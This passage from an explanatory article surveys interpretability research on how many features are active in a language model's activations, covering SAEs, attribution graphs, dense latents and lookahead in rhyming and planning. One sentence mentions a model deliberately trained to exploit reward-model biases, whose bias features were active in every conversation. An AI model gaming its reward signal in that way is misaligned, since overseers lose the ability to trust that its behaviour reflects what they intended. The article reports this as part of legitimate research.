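This is the formula for scores from 0 to 10. With the main settings, *k*ₘᵢₙ = 20, *k*ₘₐₓ = 320 and *s* = 6, a text with an estimated complexity of 3.18 gets 95 entries and one with 8.91 gets 294. Both numbers match examples in the study, and anyone can calculate them without looking at an SAE. The formula would give complex texts more entries even if they needed fewer. (The figure of 394 is above the stated maximum of 320, a discrepancy that Yao and colleagues don't explain.)

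For a physics text with a complexity score of 9.1, the SAE could activate up to 298 entries but activated only 242. For another text, with a score of 9.6, it activated all 294 allowed.

AdaptiveK rebuilt activations better than seven other types of SAE with a similar L0, all trained on the same 250,000 activations. This may be because it gives more entries to the complex texts that need them, but it also has its own three-stage training procedure. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from matching entries to complexity, because there was no control in which texts received the same range of allowances at random.

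Two further experiments on Gemma 2 suggest that matching the allowance to a text's complexity matters little. Changing *s* makes the allowance rise more gently or more steeply with complexity. At the gentlest setting, texts got between 143 and 225 entries, and the variance explained was 73.8%. At the steepest, they got between 58 and 315, and it was 74.2%. If complex texts needed several times as many features as simple ones, the gentlest setting should have explained noticeably less variance.

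Raising *k*ₘₐₓ from 320 to 640 nearly doubled the average allowance, from 214 to 415. The extra entries raised the variance explained from 74.3% to 78.9%, and there was again no sign of a natural stopping point.

The study also matches a score for a whole text with a count for a single token, but a long, complicated article can end with an ordinary word. A more direct test would score the text and then count the active entries in an ordinary BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE, which can vary the number per token without taking the text's complexity as an input.

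### How much can a sparse code hold?

A small number of active features can hold a surprising amount of information. Suppose that 100 features out of a million are active at a token. The number of bits needed to specify which ones is at most

log₂(1,000,000 choose 100) ≈ 1,468

Picking one feature from a million takes about 19.9 bits, so picking 100 in order would take about 1,993. The order doesn't matter, which removes about 525 bits and leaves about 1,468. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so the choice of active features could specify about 88 tokens, not counting any information in how strongly each feature is active.

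Even a much sparser code can carry information about several tokens. The smallest *Gemma Scope 2* setting uses 10 entries out of 16,384, and the choice of entries can carry up to 118 bits, enough to identify seven tokens. So even if the activation claim is true, an activation may represent more than the current word, the next word or the few concepts a reader would list.

These figures are upper limits on how much information the code could carry. A model would reach them only if every combination of 100 features were equally likely, but real features tend to occur together. If the million features always came in fixed groups of ten, for example, choosing 100 active features would mean choosing 10 groups out of 100,000. That takes at most 144 bits, about a tenth as many, although L0 would still be 100.

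## What does a model compute that the text does not say?

Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps, recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. If a language model takes the first step internally, some of its active features represent Texas, which the sentence never mentions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

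### How an attribution graph works

Each layer of a model like Claude consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the model's output on one text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

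The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts what the MLP will add to the residual stream. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to inspect but less accurate.

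For a given text, the researchers then add corrections for the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns at their original values, so the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The nodes of the graph are the tokens, the active features at each position, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely outputs.

Each arrow's weight is the value of the feature it starts from times the strength of the connection. Suppose a Texas feature has the value 2 and connects with strength 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a feature for capitals has the value 3 and connects to the same feature with strength 0.5. The arrows have weights of 1.2 and 1.5, so together they contribute 2.7 to the Austin feature.

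### The Dallas sentence

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features in the Dallas graph by hand, putting those with similar roles together. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

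The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with things that were not capitals.

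In one test, researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and recorded the model's California features. They then activated those features in the original Dallas sentence and suppressed the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced this answer, so the result is strong evidence that the model represents the unnamed state and uses it to choose the capital. Some swaps needed stronger activation, mainly those with places that are not US states.

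Texas adds only one concept to the five that AMR finds in the sentence, but it may add several features. One Texas feature, for example, is active on text about the state's law and government. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The model may distinguish different reasons for saying "during", or the transcoder may have split one feature into many. Either way, a count of transcoder features will be higher than a count of the ideas they stand for.

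### Partial results in arithmetic

Arithmetic can require several intermediate results at once. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". One group of features combines the approximate sizes of the numbers to get a sum near 92. Another combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. Neither partial result appears in the question or the answer.

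Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. This suggests that the two calculations are at least partly separate. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, when the same pattern would have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

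When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the one. So even a model's own explanation can leave out the intermediate results it used.

Intermediate results can also differ from what the model is about to write. The model correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" but also contribute to the multiplication. Other features, which detect the type of expression, help the model use 9 as a step rather than give it as the answer.

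The same addition features are active in text that few readers would connect with arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the reference's year, the model appears to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and get 1995. The text does not mention 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A reader would say that the text expresses a journal, a volume and a page number, but would not list this addition.

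### Bookkeeping

Texas and a sum near 92 are unwritten concepts that are easy to put into words. A later section discusses how many such concepts the J-space (the part of an activation that makes a model more likely to produce particular words) may hold. Models also track things that no reader would think to list.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it needs the number of characters so far, the width of earlier lines, the space remaining and the length of the word it plans to write.

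The researchers found ten features for the number of characters so far, each active over a range of values. At "called", the active features are one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and their relative strengths indicate the number more precisely. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that needs about six dimensions. Information that a reader would express as one number therefore takes two active features in the dictionary and about six dimensions of the vector. A low feature count can understate how many dimensions the information uses.

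Replacing the model's character count with a different one changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the six dimensions that represent the count from an early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Yet Gurnee and colleagues describe these dimensions as active on most tokens, even where the count makes little difference to the next word.

#### Dense features

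Most features are rarely active, but some are active often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a dictionary entry dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they looked for dense entries in Google DeepMind's first suite of SAEs, mainly those for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Many researchers had suspected that such entries were side effects of SAE training.

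To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25, the model's last, and identified its dense entries. They removed the part of every activation along those entries' directions, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense entries. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense entries, and dense entries still formed. Both results held for dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 entries.

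If training produced dense entries regardless of the data, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. The test is therefore good evidence that the model uses some directions in the residual stream almost constantly, but it doesn't show that each dense entry corresponds to one real feature. Sun and colleagues think some could be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and others may cover the right directions only in combination.

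Many dense entries come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE entry can't have a negative value, so two entries are needed to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The pair can thus act as a single dense feature, with one entry or the other active on most tokens.

The researchers identified six kinds of dense entry:

- **Position** entries track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The first two are most common before layer 10, while the third occurs throughout the model.
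- **Meaningful-word** entries, found in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in".
- **Context-binding** entries, mostly in the middle layers, seem to track whichever topic is current, so their meaning differs from one text to another.
- **Nullspace** entries lie in directions with little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of them control how confident the prediction is, and they become more common in the last few layers.
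- **Alphabet** entries promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter, and are dense only in the final layer.
- **PCA** entries represent the direction along which activations vary most. Their meaning is unclear.

This list covers fewer than half of the dense entries. The rest could be further bookkeeping or the mixtures that Sun and colleagues suspect.

A few dense entries can add a lot to the number active at each token. In the SAE for the final layer, 21 alphabet entries make up 20% of the dense entries, so there are about 105 dense entries in all. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they add more than ten to the average number active per token, though they make up less than 1% of the dictionary.

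### Why the count depends on the layer

The kinds of dense entry follow a broader pattern that Lindsey and colleagues saw in most of their graphs. Early features usually represent the current token or other simple properties of the input. Features in the middle represent more abstract ideas and intermediate results, such as Texas. Late features promote or suppress particular outputs, such as "Austin". (Some features prepare for words much further ahead, such as planned rhymes, which the next section covers.)

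The number of active features also varies by layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. They fixed the total at 360 active features per token, and the transcoder learned during training how to divide them among the layers. Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received an average of 0.9.

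The middle layers also seem to need more features. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer ten features instead, the transcoder left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with about 5% to 12% in the first few layers. This fits the earlier evidence that the count rises towards the middle and then falls. The division of features between layers is less reliable at the two ends. Layer 3 received 13.8 features even though it is easy to reconstruct, probably because early features can contribute to every later layer. For the same reason, the last layers need few features of their own.

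Sun and colleagues found the opposite trend at the end of Gemma 2, where the number of dense entries rises in the last two layers. This is compatible with Zhuo and colleagues' result, because they count the features that start at each layer and describe only what the MLPs add. Sun and colleagues' SAEs describe everything in the residual stream at one layer, including results from earlier layers.

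This difference also means that a single activation may not contain all 360 features. Suppose a model infers Texas in a middle layer and prepares "Austin" in a late one. The early activations contain neither, and the middle ones contain only Texas. The late activations may contain both, because Texas remains in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Results from earlier layers can also fade. Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream vector grows in magnitude from layer to layer in many models, and that new information may make the old hard to detect. An activation in Qwen3-8B-Base would contain about ten of the 360 features if every result vanished after one layer, while the final activation could contain all 360 if none faded, plus whatever attention had brought from earlier tokens. The true number could be anywhere in between, and would depend heavily on the threshold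 for calling a faint feature active.

### Active features and features that matter

Researchers can use an attribution graph to investigate which active features affected a particular output. Across all layers, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers aimed for values in the low hundreds because these made the graphs easier to interpret, so the totals, like the L0 of an SAE, are partly a choice.

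At 100 features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 active features. Ameisen and colleagues rank the graph's nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keep only the top ones, which typically removes about nine in ten.

Two scores measure what remains. Completeness is the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the text without passing through an error. If a path has three steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each, completeness is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.9³, about 0.73.

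Nodes that researchers prune from a graph count as errors. The table shows the results of different degrees of pruning on the graph for one acronym prompt.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

27 nodes account for more than half of the influence, and each further gain requires many more nodes. Even without pruning, errors limit the scores. A representative graph from the 18-layer model has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for making these graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

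A harder test is to run a model with only the selected features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, did this with sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the park, and Ben gave a ball to", where the model has to predict the recipient's name. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. With their best selection method, keeping 50 features per prompt recovered 30% of the preference in Llama-3.2-1B and 34% in Gemma 2. Keeping 200 recovered 43% and 55%, with large differences between prompts. So a small graph can include the main influences on an output but too few features to produce it.

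Chen and colleagues also found that the most active features are often not the most important. They measured how much pruning changed the model's predictions, with zero meaning no change. When they kept 200 features in Gemma 2, the change was 0.52 if they chose the features by estimated influence and 1.18 if they chose the most active ones.

Some features are active almost everywhere but matter only occasionally, like those for the character count. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant.

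The activation claim is about all active features, so a small pruned graph is little evidence for it. A feature that has no effect on the next token is still part of the vector, and it may affect a later token through attention. Inactive features can matter too. Ameisen and colleagues describe features that represent being unable to answer a question, and these are switched off by features for familiar names. Whether the model answers then depends partly on features that are missing from the graph because they are inactive.

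### Could the method be creating these features?

A sceptic could object that Texas features and lookup tables for addition belong to the transcoder rather than to Claude. Researchers trained the transcoder to use few features, then labelled and grouped them. One network can also reproduce another's output by different means.

The best reply is that changing these features in the original model changes its answers in predictable ways. The California swap is hard to explain if the features have nothing to do with states. Broader tests also support this reply. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other features and the influence that the graphs predicted.

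*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match single neurons in the original model. At one setting for Qwen 3 14B, these features make up 63% of the middle-layer features in attribution graphs and 53% of the late-layer ones. In early layers, the share is at most a third for each of the nine transcoders compared. A feature that closely matches a neuron reflects something the original model computes, although the feature's label could still be wrong.

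The interventions have several limits. The researchers' method of suppressing a feature almost guarantees an effect on the features it feeds directly, so only the effects further along, especially on the output, provide a real test. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values or far above their usual strength to change an answer. One layer after a change, the replacement model predicts the direction of the original model's response roughly correctly, but its errors grow over later layers.

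Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that unwritten intermediate results exist, but not how common they are. The interventions also don't show how many features a result takes up. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, so the Texas swap would work whether the model itself had one Texas feature or ten.

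The method could also miss intermediate results. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logic network whose workings were known. Some transcoders replaced a multi-step calculation with one-step shortcuts, which gave the right output but hid the intermediate steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, and there is preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. A graph without an intermediate step like Texas is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped that step.

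## How much of the coming text is already represented at one token?

At each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, although only one will. It may also represent information about text more than one token ahead, which is called lookahead. Both could make the number of active features larger than the number of concepts expressed, because the model is representing words that the text doesn't yet contain.

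### Candidates for the next token

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by a large matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary but only 5,120 numbers in each activation (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). Those 5,120 numbers determine all the scores, so the model can't set each token's score independently, and each active feature raises or lowers the scores of many tokens at once.

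Two features can rank hundreds of candidate words. Suppose one adds 3 to the score of every US state capital, and the other adds 4 to the score of every city in Texas. "Austin" then scores 7, "Houston" 4 and "Sacramento" 3, while unrelated words stay at 0. When these scores are converted to probabilities, "Austin" is about 20 times as likely as "Houston" and 55 times as likely as "Sacramento".

Possible next words can share features when they have something in common. If a text could continue with either of two unrelated words, the model probably needs different features for each. Even so, the number of possible next words is a very poor guide to the number of active features.

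### Why a model would look further ahead

Sometimes the right next token depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Using attribution graphs, they found that the 14-billion-parameter model already has features for "accountant" active at the word "is", and that these activate other features that promote "an".

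Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to predict "an". When a model had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and seems to be the default. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a".

Hanna and Ameisen found the same mechanism in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are". They use this example to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and doesn't look ahead, since "is 1" is much less plausible as a unit.

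In these examples, information about a later word is useful immediately, but that need not be the case. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two explanations for lookahead:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something at one position because a later position will need it, even if this doesn't help to predict the next token.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the information that helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

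They tested these explanations by changing how models learn. Ordinary training minimises the total error

*L* = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₜ

where *L*₁ is the error in predicting the token after position 1, and so on. Position 5 can read position 2 through attention, so what the model computes at position 2 affects *L*₅ as well as *L*₂. Ordinary training takes both effects into account. "Myopic" training ignores the effect on *L*₅, although position 5 can still read whatever position 2 happens to contain. If pre-caching matters, a myopic model should make worse predictions than an ordinary one. If breadcrumbs explain everything, the two should do about equally well.

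A transformer trained on an artificial dataset learned to pre-cache. On natural language, the breadcrumbs hypothesis explained the results better, especially in small models, but pre-caching became more important as models grew. Current models are far larger than those in the 2024 experiments, so they may pre-cache more.

Only pre-caching adds to the feature count. It adds features that have no immediate use, whereas breadcrumbs are features the model would need for the next token anyway.

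### Beliefs about what is producing the text

Lookahead need not be about particular words. Some processes are always in one of several hidden states. At each step, such a process emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. This set of probabilities is called the belief state, and it contains all the information that past tokens give about future ones.

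A belief state can include information that doesn't help predict the next token. Suppose tokens come in threes. The first two are fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the third is 1 if the flips differed or 0 if they matched. The first flip doesn't help predict the second, but the belief state still includes the first flip because the third token depends on it.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of processes like this and recorded their activations at every position. One process had three hidden states, so a belief about its current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Theory predicts that the belief states of this process form a fractal within the triangle. The researchers looked for a linear projection of the final residual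 stream that would recover these beliefs, and found a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations closely matched the fractal. This is strong evidence that these transformers represent beliefs about the source of their input, and not just a ranking of next tokens.

A belief state also doesn't have to be sparse. All three probabilities can be well above zero at every token, so the two dimensions that represent them are always in use. A belief about a process with 100 hidden states could need 99 numbers. But if the state consists of two independent parts with ten possible values each, separate beliefs about the parts need only 9 + 9 = 18. The state behind human writing includes what the writer knows, wants and intends to say next, and it has vastly more possible values than the state of any of these processes. A language model can only approximate beliefs about it, and the number of features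 the model needs depends on how it simplifies those beliefs.

### The rhyming couplet

The best-known evidence of lookahead in a large language model comes from a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, because they expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

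Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because the "rabbit" features had also promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a". When the researchers added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. Making the same changes at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

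In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They used one network to describe an activation in prose and another to turn the prose back into an activation. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit".

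To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The difference between the two gave them a direction to add to the model's own activation at the newline.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. One such line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the conversion back from prose may be inaccurate.

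Both experiments provide good evidence that the activation at the newline affects a word six words after the start of the next line. They also show that the model represented more than one candidate, since "habit" was available to replace "rabbit". The first line expresses neither concept.

### Other models and the same task

Other models can write rhyming couplets without this kind of lookahead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no features that point to a later word and that, when suppressed, change both that word and the words leading up to it.

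Instead, a group of features for sounds like "et" and a group for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" at the last moment. This is a real example of shared features picking out a single candidate, like the invented features for capitals and Texas.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. They subtracted the average activation at the end of lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", from the average for another, such as "-ight", and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at a single token. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

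To check whether the earlier words in the second line lead towards the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the rhyming word, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models of this size.

That conclusion depends partly on where they changed the activation. Changing it at the last word of the first line worked in every model. But the model has already read "wing" by then, so an activation that represents its "-ing" sound contains no information about the coming text. The model could retrieve the sound later and only then look for a rhyme. An effect from changing the activation at the newline is better evidence of lookahead, and that effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

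Ma and Rui studied the same question in 14 models. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the newline, an average of about eight tokens before that word. In the largest model of each family (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), these probes did clearly better than probes at the token after the newline, so the activation at the newline seems to hold extra information about the rhyme.

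They then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing it at every layer changed the rhyme 67% of the time. In the other 13 models, the same replacement changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Those models read the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line and hardly used the copy at the newline. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 13 included Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger.

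Hanna and Ameisen's results for Qwen-3 are similar. The models often identified what to rhyme with, but even the larger ones rarely chose a word far in advance and wrote toward it. So the word-level plans found in Claude are real, but they are not typical of all language models.

### How far lookahead reaches

Rhymes are unusual because a poem's form fixes where an important word will go. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate with each extra token of distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The information may still have been present. A linear probe for Qwen3-32B has about 778 million weights (5,120 × 151,936), and the researchers trained it on only 1,000 short passages, so it could easily have missed a weak signal.

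Xu, Yu and colleagues (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, 2026) found a similarly short range when models reason in writing before answering. They tested Qwen3-32B and a model with 7 billion parameters on 12 tasks. In the smaller model, which they had trained on those tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. The first of these is the model's ordinary next-token prediction, so only the second counts as lookahead. The range was longer on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

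Exact tokens are hard to predict because models usually choose each token partly at random, so the later wording isn't settled even if the content is. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the final answer. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. After the model had counted the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

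On questions about common sense and general knowledge, early activations predicted the answer better than chance. But these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately, so they probably reflect a rough first guess rather than reasoning completed in advance.

#### Whole paragraphs

An activation might contain the subject of the next paragraph without its exact words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Parascopes*, using the activations at paragraph breaks in text written by Llama 3.2 3B. They tried to reconstruct the next paragraph in two ways. In one, they copied the activations into a fresh run of the model with no other text and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that another system could turn into text.

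For comparison, they gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph and let it continue. The table shows how close the results were to the original.

| Information available | Average similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First 5 tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First 10 tokens of the paragraph | – | 51% | – |
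| Activations copied into a fresh run | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activations through a linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues describe the result as comparable to 5 to 10 tokens of lookahead. This figure measures how much information about the coming text can be decoded from the activations, not how far ahead that information extends. The researchers could often decode the subject of a whole paragraph but seldom its details. When they tried to decode an outline of the entire response from the activations just before it began, they recovered the general subject about 60% of the time and little else.

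Some of this may reflect the current subject rather than lookahead. A text about volcanoes will probably still be about volcanoes in the next paragraph, so an activation that represents only the current subject would score well. A further experiment with Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem by using texts that change subject, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. The researchers decoded text from activations around the break and measured its similarity to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of subjects, the similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

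The new subject therefore seems to appear at the break. The method could exaggerate how suddenly it appears, because a model that receives an activation from the middle of a sentence tends to finish that sentence first, even if the activation also contains the next subject. Still, the result is consistent with the couplet result, where the newline was the important position.

#### Tasks that need a longer view

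The range also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two artificial tasks: continuing sentences from an invented grammar, and writing a route from start to finish given a list of connections between numbered points.

The researchers compressed all of the model's activations before its first output token into one of a fixed set of codes. They did the same for the final activation used to produce each output token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

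In the grammar task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value over ten tokens, but it did not decline steadily in the route task. On short routes, the early activations shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the destination, as a person might. Their codes cover the activations at every token of the input, so any one activation may contain much less.

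Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 programming problems that Gemma-2-2B had solved. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, while the other 36 were unclear. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by each pair's second item. Programmers number items from 0, so the solution needed a "1" near the end of the line. Features for that "1" were already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, and its code sorted the list incorrectly.

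### How many features does lookahead take?

As with the earlier probe for text complexity, successful decoding doesn't show how many features hold the information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many later numbers from the current one, even though the model needs no features for the later numbers. Conversely, a model could use dozens of features for a single word it is about to write.

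Nainani and colleagues provide one of the few relevant figures. They grouped SAE entries that pointed to the same future token, meaning that the token was among those each entry promotes most strongly. The groups had about 50 entries on average. If all 50 were active at one token, a single future word would add as many features as some SAEs allow in total at one token.

That reading is probably too high. A group's members must by definition share a layer and position, but a later step of the method follows groups across several positions, so it is unclear how many members were active together. Some entries also promoted unrelated tokens along with a future token, and may have had little to do with that future token. Still, the figure suggests that counting one feature per planned word would be too low for SAEs.

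Models can also prepare for several continuations at once. On a problem that needed a formula containing "(n+2)", the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the right one.

In their route task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a model's activations held some information about a correct route it did not choose. Each map had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. When a model trained in the usual way chose one correct route, its earlier activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, which were harder for the model, the ratio was only 1.45.

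If lookahead adds many features at line and paragraph breaks, an average L0 would barely show it. Suppose one token in 20 has 50 extra active features that represent upcoming text. The average would rise by only 2.5, even though the count at those tokens might double.

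## How much of the earlier text is still represented at one token?

The activation vector at a token can also contain information about earlier text. When a model reaches the word "costs" a hundred pages into a cookbook, the number of features active there depends partly on how much information about those pages that one vector contains.

### How earlier text reaches the current token

Attention in each layer works through units called heads. A head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It reads some information from each position, multiplies it by that position's weight, and adds the sum of the results to the current token's residual stream. At "costs", a head might give a weight of 0.8 to "euros" and 0.2 to "three", so the vector at "costs" receives information mostly about the currency.

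The activations at earlier positions remain available, so the model doesn't have to copy everything forward. It can leave the number of eggs at "Twelve" and look it up at any later token where it is needed. Most models in the rhyme experiments looked up the rhyme this way.

A layer can read only what earlier layers computed at previous tokens, so the first layers at one token cannot use what the last layers computed at the token before. Anything that affects the next-token prediction must also reach the current token's vector by the last layer.

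Models also seem to collect information at certain tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, and that information about a person or place concentrates at the last token of the name. At later tokens, the model can then attend to that one position instead of every token in the sentence or name. The amount of context in an activation therefore probably varies a lot from token to token.

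### Recovering the text from an activation

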